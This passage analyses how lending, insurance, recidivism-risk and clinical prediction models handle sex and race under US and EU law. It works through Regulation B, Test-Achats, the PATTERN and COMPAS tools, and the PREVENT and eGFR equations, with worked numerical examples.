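Overall accuracy hardly changed. Coots and colleagues measured it as the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, which is 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at this measure would conclude that race and gender didn't matter, even though the approval rate for Black borrowers fell by three percentage points.

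### Data that lenders may not collect

Kelley and colleagues could compare men and women because Home Credit had recorded their gender. An American lender offering credit cards or car loans usually has no record of gender. Section 1002.5 of Regulation B prohibits it from asking applicants about their race, color, religion, national origin or sex, on the theory that a loan officer who doesn't know these things cannot act on them.

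The section has exceptions. Mortgage lenders must ask for this information when someone buys or refinances a main home, so that regulators can check for discrimination. Any lender may also ask in order to run a "self-test" of its compliance, but it may not use the answers to judge an application. Outside mortgages, a lender that has not set up such a test cannot directly check whether its model treats men and women, or Black and white applicants, differently.

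Lenders and regulators therefore estimate race from other facts. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their neighborhood:

P(race | surname, neighborhood) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(neighborhood | race)

For example, suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighborhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. A resident with that surname then has a 75% chance of being Black, because 0.5 × 0.0003 is three times 0.5 × 0.0001. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited had estimated race this way and gender from first names. They warn that such estimates may make racial disparities look considerably smaller than they are.

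The method is good enough to reveal a large problem in a portfolio of 80,000 loans. It is less useful to a small lender, and its errors do not average out when it is applied to a single applicant.

### The 2026 rule and the lawsuits against it

If a lender's group-blind model overcharges women, the most direct correction is to add gender to the model, but that is disparate treatment, which is unlawful. Until this year, the disparity itself could also count as unlawful disparate impact. Following the policy of Executive Order 14281, the CFPB removed the disparate-impact prohibition from Regulation B in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21.

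The dispute is about what Congress meant in 1976. The text of ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics and does not mention effects. But in a report that year, a Senate committee invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve relied on that history when it wrote disparate impact into the regulation in 1977. The CFPB now relies on the text. It received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

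The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which had been the main legal way for a lender to take race or sex into account. ECOA allows lenders to set up programs for people with special social needs, and the older regulation let a for-profit lender limit such a program to a group that would otherwise probably be refused credit or offered worse terms. For example, a bank could offer down-payment help to Black first-time buyers under a written plan. Such a program used race to decide who was eligible, not to predict who would repay.

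For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex in special purpose credit programs, and programs based on other characteristics, such as age, have to meet tighter conditions. NCLC, a consumer law center, believes this practically ends such programs at for-profit lenders. In June the CFPB withdrew its advice on how to design them, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) reports that nearly 58,000 people bought homes or otherwise benefited between 2022 and 2024 through programs backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders.

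The Alliance and three other organizations sued the CFPB in Washington, DC, on May 27. One of them, SolasAI, sells software that tests models for disparities. The plaintiffs argue that the agency exceeded its authority and ignored the comments it received. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law blog, notes that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so lenders have to follow it during the case. The two sides will finish filing their arguments on January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

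*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reported that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed a second lawsuit in Boston on October 29. Neither court had issued a decision on the rule by early December. On August 4, a federal appeals court upheld a lender's victory over a disparate-impact claim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had urged that court to hold that ECOA allows no such claims, but the Chamber's summary of the decision mentions only the much narrower point that the lower court had not abused its discretion.

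Lenders also have to consider laws that the CFPB cannot change. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. ECOA leaves in place state laws that protect applicants more than it does. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly because its model used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants. The state could act whether or not the model contained race, so a national lender probably has to test its group-blind model for the strictest state in which it lends.

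### Equal insurance premiums for men and women

Insurance raises the same problem more directly, because an insurer's business is to predict claims accurately and charge accordingly. European insurers used to charge men and women different premiums because women live longer than men and young men have more car accidents than young women.

The EU's 2004 directive on goods and services required member states to end sex-based differences in insurance premiums and benefits, but allowed them to keep proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer organization Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's constitutional court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exemption was valid.

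In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exemption that let insurers price by sex. The EU's Council, defending the directive, doubted whether men and women were in comparable situations when their risks differed. The judges replied that the directive assumed their situations were comparable. They held that an exemption with no end date would let member states put off equal treatment forever, which was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They did not dispute the statistics. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, had gone further, arguing that life expectancy also depends on work, diet, smoking and exercise, and that insurers used sex largely because it was easy to record.

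Since the ruling took effect on December 21, 2012, insurers in the EU have had to offer men and women the same premiums on new contracts. Suppose a car insurer expects to pay out €600 a year for a young man and €400 for a young woman. If half its customers are men, it must charge everyone €500 to cover the claims, so each woman pays €100 more than her expected cost. Women also lose from equal premiums on term life insurance, which used to be cheaper for women than for men, but they gain on annuities, which pay an income until death and used to cost women more.

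A single premium can also change who buys insurance. If enough women drop out that men make up 60% of customers, the premium has to rise to 0.6 × €600 + 0.4 × €400 = €520, which may lead more women to drop out. This risk is smaller for car insurance, which drivers must have by law, than for life insurance, which is usually optional.

The European Commission's December 2011 guidelines allow insurers to keep collecting customers' sex and using it to estimate total claims, as long as individual premiums do not depend on it. Insurers may also use factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if those factors affect risk in their own right. This is close to what Kelley and colleagues call the middle regime. It lets insurers check how their prices affect men and women, whereas Regulation B prevents most American lenders from collecting the data they would need for such a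 check.

*Test-Achats* concerned sex alone. Insurers can still charge a 20-year-old driver more than a driver of 45, subject to national law.

States set most of the rules for American insurers, because *Manhart* applied to the employer that ran the pension plan, not to insurers selling policies to the public. California has barred car insurers from using gender since 2019, while life insurers in most states still charge men more than women of the same age. For health insurance, the federal Affordable Care Act lets insurers selling to individuals or small businesses charge an older adult up to three times as much as a younger one, but requires them to charge men and women the same.

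## Recidivism prediction: separate models for men and women, and the exclusion of race

The US federal prison service predicts recidivism, meaning a return to crime after punishment, with separate models for men and women, none of which uses race. It uses these predictions to help decide how soon a prisoner can leave. By contrast, an American lender may not use an applicant's sex to decide on a loan.

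Most recidivism tools predict arrests rather than crimes. The federal tool counts any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, except arrests for traffic offenses other than drunk driving. This measure misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest and counts mistaken arrests as reoffending.

Many probation departments rely on recidivism predictions when they advise judges on bail, sentencing and admission to drug court, according to the American Judges Association's *Risk Assessment* (2016). Probation officers use them to decide how closely to supervise someone after release, and prisons use them to set security levels and prepare parole hearings.

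### How PATTERN scores men and women

The First Step Act of 2018 lets many federal prisoners earn credits toward leaving prison early and requires the Bureau of Prisons to assess each prisoner's risk. The Bureau uses PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the Justice Department introduced in 2019 and has revised several times. PATTERN has separate models and cut-offs for men and women because their risk factors differ, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Bureau's policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives*, dated May 7, 2026, still names PATTERN as the tool in use.

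PATTERN consists of four models. Each sex has one for any recidivism, called the general model, and one for violent recidivism. Each model adds and subtracts points for facts such as age, criminal history and behavior in prison, then converts the total into a minimum, low, medium or high rating. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) sets out the points. Here are the general scores of a man and a woman with the same record:

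| Fact on record | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 28 | 28 | 24 |
| 4 to 6 criminal history points | 16 | 16 |
| High-school diploma | −2 | −6 |
| Drug problem, no treatment completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 34 |
| Rating | Medium | Low |

Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in good standing. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both the general and the violent model earn 15 days, or about two extra months a year. Both of these prisoners rate low for violence, but only the woman rates low enough on the general model to get the extra credit. The man must also petition the warden to use the credits he has earned.

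Separate models sometimes favor the man. Suppose instead that neither of them has a diploma, both broke a minor prison rule last month, and both have completed 11 programs. The man now scores 36, which is low, and the woman scores 39, which is medium. A recent rule violation adds more points to her score than to his, and completing programs takes fewer off. A coupled classifier could not produce this reversal, because sex would shift every score by the same amount.

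### What the separate models achieve

For the Institute's latest review, two outside researchers calculated the scores of 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, and checked what happened to them over three years. The results for the general models were:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 35,136 | 5,157 |
| Recidivated, everyone | 46.8% | 31.4% |
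| Recidivated, minimum risk | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Recidivated, low risk | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Recidivated, medium risk | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| Recidivated, high risk | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| Non-recidivists rated medium or high | 29% | 11% |
| Recidivists rated minimum or low | 30% | 64% |

Women recidivated much less than men overall, but the rates within each rating were fairly close, so a "medium" rating indicates nearly the same risk for both. The models also rank people almost equally well. The chance that a random recidivist has a higher score than a random non-recidivist is 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women.

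The last two rows look less even between men and women. Among people who did not reoffend, women were much less likely than men to have been rated medium or high risk. Among those who did, women were much more likely to have been rated low risk. Most women score below the cut-off, so when the model misclassifies a woman, it tends to rate her risk too low.

The models that predict violent rearrest work less well for women. Of the women rated high risk for violence, 21.4% had a violent rearrest, compared with 38.7% of the men with the same rating. Only 285 women in the whole group had a violent rearrest, which is very few for fitting or checking a model.

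All these people left prison before the Bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020, so the review tests how well the scores would have predicted recidivism, but not whether awarding credits according to the scores changed anyone's behavior. The next review was due to cover the first prisoners whose scores had been used, but in January 2026 GAO still listed the August 2024 review as the most recent.

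### A tool that ignores sex

Many older tools had no women's version. Developers built and first tested them largely on men, and researchers checked them on women much later, according to *On Behalf of Women Offenders* (2012). Most of these checks found that the tools predicted women's recidivism. But by then it was too late to add the needs that specialists considered most relevant to women, so prison programs did not address those needs.

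A risk assessment tool can predict recidivism in both sexes and still overestimate women's risk. In *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2016), Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp studied 14,310 federal offenders to test the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use and which leaves out gender. The PCRA strongly predicted arrests for both sexes but "overestimates women's likelihood of recidivism," according to *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, Palo Alto University's summary for practitioners. Women scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than men on average because their criminal records were shorter, but they were also less likely to be arrested again than men with the same score.

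Suppose, for example, that a tool gives 100 people the same score, 80 men and 20 women, and police later arrest 40 of the men and 5 of the women. The tool reports a 45% risk for everyone, but the arrest rate is 50% for the men and 25% for the women. A judge or probation officer who trusts the score will treat the women too harshly. Correcting the error lowers the women's reported risk to 25% but raises the men's to 50%, which gives the men a reason to complain.

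### Gender at sentencing

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis argued that a risk report used at his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because it took his gender into account and partly because its maker, Northpointe, kept the method secret. Police had linked him to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited the report, which came from a commercial tool called COMPAS and rated him a high risk.

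In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected Loomis's appeal over the use of the COMPAS risk assessment at his sentencing. The justices reasoned that a tool that considers gender is more accurate because men reoffend more often than women, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports. They also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his gender. The judge had independent reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the report, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Either finding would have defeated the gender claim, so the ruling is weaker support for sex-specific models than it first appears.

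The ruling also bars judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, though they may use it to divert a low-risk offender from prison or to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry warnings, including one that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minorities as high risk, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016).

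The justices did not settle how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. A tool that works the way the state described gives the top score to the riskiest tenth of each sex, even though the men in that tenth probably reoffend more often than the women. The accuracy argument therefore supports only the method Loomis described. A developer who wants to rely on the case has to use sex to predict actual risk, as PATTERN does, and not merely to rank people within their own sex.

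Loomis did not claim that the tool denied him equal protection, but the law professor Sonja Starr had already made that argument about such tools in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014). She argued that sentencing people by scores that include demographic and socioeconomic facts is unconstitutional discrimination, "sanitized by scientific language." Since *Craig v. Boren*, an accurate generalization about men and women has not been enough to justify treating them differently, and Starr did not think the tools could offer a stronger justification. She argued that their predictions about individuals are very imprecise, that there is little evidence they beat judges' own estimates, and that tools without the objectionable inputs would probably do about as well.

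Starr also argued that a judge choosing between two years and six needs to know how each sentence would change the defendant's behavior, which a risk score doesn't measure. A man with a 60% risk might still have a 60% risk after four more years in prison. In a randomized experiment with fictional cases, she found signs that risk scores lead people to give more weight to future crime and less to other considerations, such as how serious the offense was.

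Skeem and her colleagues' results are the best reply to the claim that sex adds little to prediction. Starr may be right that dropping sex hardly changes a tool's overall accuracy, but the error falls almost entirely on women, who are a small minority of offenders. Coots and colleagues found a similar pattern in lending. Whether Starr is right that risk scores address the wrong question depends on why the judge wants the score. If the aim is to keep dangerous people in custody, the judge needs to know the risk on release. If the aim is to reform the defendant, she is right that the score doesn't help.

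The reply doesn't settle the constitutional objection, because a man still gets a worse score than a woman with an identical record. The women in *Manhart* made essentially the same complaint and won, although under an employment statute. The objection seems strongest where a score lengthens a sentence and weakest where it helps a probation officer choose how often to meet someone. PATTERN falls in between, since it doesn't change the sentence but affects how much of it a prisoner serves in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so it has not decided the question.

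### Why the tools leave out race

The Supreme Court did consider a racial prediction that year. A Texas jury had convicted Duane Buck of capital murder, and state law allowed a death sentence only if the jury found that he was likely to commit violence in the future. Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist, who testified that Buck probably would not, but also said that being Black made violence statistically more likely (UNC School of Government, 2017). The jury sentenced Buck to death.

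In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Court granted Buck relief because no competent lawyer would have introduced such evidence. It did so even though the defense had introduced the evidence and its overall conclusion favored Buck. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the "law punishes people for what they do, not who they are," which the Death Penalty Information Center quotes, and that punishing someone for an immutable characteristic contradicts this principle.

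The case was about the quality of Buck's lawyer and did not decide what a risk tool may contain. But it leaves little doubt that the Court would reject a race coefficient at sentencing, which would face strict scrutiny in any case. Sex is usually immutable too, as is a person's age on the day of sentencing, so Roberts's principle, read literally, would also condemn sex-specific models. The Wisconsin court did not have to address this problem because it had decided *Loomis* seven months earlier.

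Even without the legal barrier, race would be a dangerous input, because arrests measure policing as well as crime. Leaving mistaken arrests aside, a group's arrest rate is the product of two things:

P(arrest) = P(offense) × P(arrest | offense)

Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offense after release. Police catch half the offenders in one group and three quarters in the other, whose neighborhoods they patrol more heavily, so the arrest rates are 20% and 30%. Separate models trained on these arrests would lead a judge to believe that the second group is 50% more likely to reoffend, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Both models would appear perfectly calibrated when checked against later arrests, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

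Leaving race out reduces this problem but does not remove it. Earlier arrests and convictions feed into a person's criminal history, which is worth up to 40 points in PATTERN's general models, more than any other item. PATTERN's record by race shows what remains. The Institute compared people who had the same score and measured how much more or less often each group recidivated than white people of the same sex, in percentage points:

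| Group | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |

\* Small enough to be chance.

A minus sign means that the model overstates the group's risk relative to white people. For Black men and women, it overstates the risk of general recidivism and understates the risk of violent recidivism. The general error is probably larger than the 6.6 and 7.9 points measured from arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, arrest data understate the gap in actual offending. The same bias could explain some or all of the difference in violent recidivism, so those figures are harder to interpret.

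Among men who did not recidivate, 41% of Black men missed the extra credit because they had a medium or high general rating, compared with 19% of white men. Modeling each race separately would lower Black prisoners' scores for general recidivism but raise their scores for violent recidivism, and a prisoner needs a low rating on both to earn the credit. Separate models would also raise Native Americans' general scores. It is therefore not clear that the groups with the strongest complaints would gain.

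The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to reduce such disparities as far as possible, but the Constitution probably rules out the most direct way of doing so. In 2022 the attorney general changed the cut-offs of the general models, which reduced the racial impact. The Institute has also explored training PATTERN on new convictions instead of new arrests, and the Bureau began work on the data with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. In January 2026 GAO reported that it was too early to tell whether the agencies could collect and use conviction data. Training on convictions would exclude mistaken arrests, but uneven policing would still distort the data because convictions follow arrests.

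Arrest data may distort the comparison between men and women too. Skeem and her colleagues also measured recidivism by arrests, so women's lower rate could partly reflect the police leniency toward women that Justice Brennan suspected in *Craig v. Boren*. Leniency is unlikely to explain the whole gap, at least for violence, since 18.9% of the men in PATTERN's review had a new arrest for violence, compared with 5.5% of the women.

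### When ignoring group differences breaks the law

Canada's prison service got into legal trouble for not checking whether its assessment tools worked for a particular group. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the service assessed Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner, with five statistical and psychological tools, whose results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and temporary releases. Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, objected that nobody had shown the tools to be accurate for Indigenous people.

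The service said in 2005 that it would review its tools, and two courts relied on that promise when they dismissed an earlier case of Ewert's in 2007. It never finished that research, according to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), the majority held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. Developers had built and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and the service had known for years of the concern that they might be less accurate for Indigenous people.

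The correctional service had to find out whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners and stop relying on any that did not, but the judges did not order separate models. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about him or about Indigenous prisoners in general. He lost his constitutional claims, including the one for discrimination, so the ruling rests on a duty of accuracy that applies to every prisoner. Using the same tool for everyone was not a defense, because an unvalidated tool can still leave one group with less accurate information in its files.

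The federal Bureau of Prisons checks PATTERN by race, and the results for Native Americans are poor. Among men with a minimum or low general rating, 53% of Native Americans recidivated, compared with 26% of white men. One year's releases included 1,421 Native American men, which may be enough to train a simple separate model, but only 248 Native American women and 96 Asian women. Only one of the Asian women had a violent rearrest, so even if the law allowed a separate violence model for them, the Bureau would need many more years of data to train it.

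## Healthcare: where group-specific models are accepted and where they have been withdrawn

American doctors have long used separate models for men and women to predict heart attacks, and few people object. For a decade they also used separate models for Black and white patients, until the American Heart Association published replacements without race in 2023. Kidney and lung specialists removed race from their standard formulas at about the same time but kept sex and age. Group-specific models are more readily accepted in medicine than in lending or sentencing, but acceptance depends on the attribute.

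Almost every medical chart records sex and age, which doctors need to interpret even simple tests. The World Health Organization defines anemia as a hemoglobin level below 13 grams per deciliter in men and below 12 in women who aren't pregnant. A laboratory that applied the men's limit to everyone would report many healthy women as anemic.

A more important reason is that a doctor who rates a patient as high risk usually offers treatment, while a lender who rates an applicant as high risk refuses the loan or charges more. Doctor and patient therefore both want the estimate to be right. This is why Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, treat healthcare as a field where non-maleficence is a core principle. Medical outcomes are also usually better recorded than crime. A heart attack normally shows up in hospital records, whereas an arrest depends on where the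 police were looking. Still, the records of people who rarely see a doctor leave out diseases that were never diagnosed.

The shared interest ends when a health prediction decides who gets something limited. Donor kidneys are scarce, insurers want to avoid paying for unnecessary care, and a veteran's lung test can determine a disability payment. In such cases a patient loses out if the model rates him as healthier than he is, which makes his position more like a loan applicant's.

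### What federal law asks of a hospital

Almost every American hospital takes federal money through Medicare or Medicaid, so Title VI's ban on racial discrimination applies to it. Title VI doesn't cover sex or age, but Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers both, along with disability, in health programs that receive federal money.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its current rule under Section 1557 in 2024. One provision, 45 CFR 92.210, governs "patient care decision support tools". As HHS explained in the Federal Register (2024), the term covers anything a hospital or insurer uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a machine-learning model. It includes software that judges whether a patient's rehabilitation is medically necessary, but not tools for billing, scheduling or staffing that have no bearing on patient care. Under the text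 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a hospital must:

- not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools;
- make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these attributes;
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The general ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. All three apply to the hospital that uses the model, not the company that sells it. Many providers objected that they don't know how the software they buy works. HHS kept the duties but requires only reasonable efforts to meet them, and it decided against making hospitals tell patients which tools they use.

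The rule does not bar race as an input. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, gave kidney function as an example in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). An older equation gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same test result. The office wrote that a hospital could keep using the equation if it made reasonable efforts to ensure that no patient recorded as Black lost a referral or a transplant place that they would have qualified for if recorded as "non-Black". In practice the hospital would have to calculate both results and act on whichever gave the patient more care. A cautious lender does much the same when it scores older applicants on two scorecards and keeps the higher score.

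The office also suggested that hospitals look for risky tools by testing whether a tool's output varies with the recorded race, sex or age. Zafar and colleagues use the same test to define disparate treatment. Under the rule, a model that fails the test is not itself a violation, but the hospital must then investigate how its staff use the model. How thorough the investigation must be depends partly on the hospital's size, what researchers had published about the tool, and what the vendor disclosed.

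The civil rights office expects to scrutinize race more closely than age, which it considers more likely to have a clinical purpose. The older age discrimination regulations, which Section 1557 incorporates, go further than most laws in allowing proxies. They let a health program use age in place of another characteristic if measuring that characteristic in each person is impractical.

For sex, the Section 1557 rule instead prohibits different treatment that causes any individual "more than de minimis harm", meaning more than trivial harm. Separate heart models for men and women should normally be allowed, since a more accurate estimate helps the patient. But the words "any individual" recall *Manhart*. It is unclear whether a woman at unusually high risk could complain if the women's model led to her being refused treatment that she might have received under the men's model.

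### The rule in late 2026

The provision on decision support tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only insofar as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS did not include the provision on tools in the list of affected sections it published in the Federal Register (2026). In June HHS (2026) said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex. The civil rights office's letter is less secure because it dates from the last days of the Biden administration, the office has a new director, and such letters do not bind courts.

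On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, effective immediately. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. A 2001 Supreme Court decision already prevented patients from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so in practice no one can now bring such a claim, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

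The change to the Title VI regulations has probably also removed the ban on discriminatory effects from the Section 1557 rule, which takes its specific prohibitions on race from those regulations. The rule's own general ban on discrimination remains. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers for older people, however, considers the change limited to Title VI.

Pulse oximeters, which are clip-on sensors, tend to overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which can delay their care. The civil rights office listed them in its letter as a tool that may require mitigation, even though they don't take race as an input. HHS would now find it harder to pursue a hospital over them without evidence of intent to discriminate.

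The July rule does not make a model that uses race easier to defend. It also deleted a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that adopted a race-adjusted model because it sent more Black patients for screening could have relied on that provision. The hospital now has to defend the model under Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination. Courts read that ban as applying the constitutional standard, which *Students for Fair Admissions* made harder to meet.

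A hospital that uses race in a prediction model has a better argument than a university that uses it in admissions, because saving lives is a more concrete aim than training future leaders. Under strict scrutiny, however, a judge would also ask whether the hospital could do as well without using race. The answer varies by model, so medical research on removing race from these models is also legal evidence.

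### The case against race correction

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists 13 clinical tools that adjusted their results for race. Many of the adjustments directed attention or resources away from Black patients. For example, a heart-failure score from the American Heart Association added three points for any patient who was not Black. A higher score meant a greater risk of dying in the hospital, so the adjustment could lead a doctor to think a Black patient had less need of a cardiologist. The association gave no rationale for it.

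Another tool estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean, and it lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women. The study behind it had found that marital status and type of insurance also predicted success, but the developers left both out. Including race without those two factors could lead doctors to see a biological difference where there may have been a social one. The developers released a version without race in 2021.

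Vyas and colleagues wanted developers to ask whether the evidence for a race correction is sound, whether a plausible mechanism explains the difference, and whether the correction would reduce or worsen inequality. They did not argue for ignoring race altogether. They cataloged the tools and commented on them, but did not test whether the tools would predict better or worse without race. The answer varies from tool to tool.

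### Heart risk: from four models to two

The Pooled Cohort Equations, which the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published in 2013, estimate the chance that a person aged 40 to 79 will have a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. There are four of them, so they are split classifiers on race and sex at once. The guideline that introduced them included an example of a person aged 55 who doesn't smoke or have diabetes, with total cholesterol of 213, HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120:

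| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Man | 5.3% | 6.1% |

Sex makes more difference here than race. Doctors had no equation for Asian or Hispanic patients, and the guideline suggested using the one for white patients.

Splitting the data four ways left some groups small, with records of 11,240 white women but only 1,647 Black men. Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations* that a third of the Black adults eligible for the equations got extreme estimates, either below 70% or above 250% of the estimate for a white adult with otherwise identical risk factors. Biology seems unlikely to explain differences that are so large and go in both directions, so the models for Black patients had probably fitted noise. The researchers also found that the equations overestimated risk by about 20% on average across all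 groups.

The replacement, PREVENT, has separate equations for men and women and none by race. In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2023) used data on about 6.6 million adults, half to build the equations and half to test them. PREVENT covers adults from age 30, adds kidney function as an input and predicts heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes. Doctors can also include an index of neighborhood deprivation. On the ranking measure that Coots and colleagues used for loans, where random guessing gets 0.5, PREVENT typically scored 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men in the test data.

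PREVENT usually gives lower risks than the older equations, so fewer people qualify for treatment at the same threshold. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, applied both sets of equations to a national survey sample of 7,765 adults. If doctors had switched equations but kept the same thresholds, 14.3 million fewer Americans would have received or qualified for statins and 2.6 million fewer for blood-pressure drugs. They estimated that this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The change affected a larger share of Black adults than white adults.

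These figures don't isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT also uses different inputs and newer data, from a period when heart disease was less common. The 2017 American blood-pressure guideline recommended drugs for otherwise healthy people with mildly raised pressure if their ten-year risk was at least 10% on the old equations. The 2025 guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the threshold to 7.5%. A developer who replaces a split model therefore has to reconsider the threshold, or the new model will change who gets treated for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute.

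### One patient and two kidney equations

Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Laboratories measure creatinine and use an equation to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. A young healthy adult has an eGFR of about 100, and kidney failure begins below 15.

The equation that most American laboratories adopted after 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the underlying studies, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants whose kidneys filtered equally well. For a man whose creatinine, in milligrams per deciliter, is above 0.9, the 2009 equation is

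eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

and its 2021 replacement is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

Women have a different creatinine constant and a small multiplier of their own in both versions. Take a man of 60 with a creatinine level of 3.5:

| Equation | Recorded as Black | Recorded as another race |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| 2021 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

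In the United States, a patient who isn't on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a donor kidney once his estimated kidney function (eGFR) is 20 or lower. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation gave patients recorded as Black a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, which could delay their eligibility. When a white man's eGFR reached 20, a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine had an eGFR of 23.2. If the Black man's eGFR then fell by 3 points a year, he would start to accumulate waiting time about a year later.

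The 2021 equation helps him, but its errors are not smaller overall. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared several equations with direct measurements of filtration in 4,050 people who had not contributed to building them. The typical (median) errors, with a plus sign where the equation overestimated kidney function, were:

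| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, leaving the multiplier out | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Simply deleting the multiplier, as some hospitals did at first, produced the largest error in the table. Fitting a new equation without race spread the error across both groups, as a group-blind model generally does. For Black patients, the error stayed about the same size but changed direction, so the equation now slightly underestimates their kidney function and no longer delays referral. Estimates for other patients became less accurate, and a white man whose eGFR was 19 under the old equation now has about 20.3 and must wait longer. Underestimates can also harm Black patients, because doctors reduce or stop some drugs, such as metformin for diabetes, when eGFR is low.

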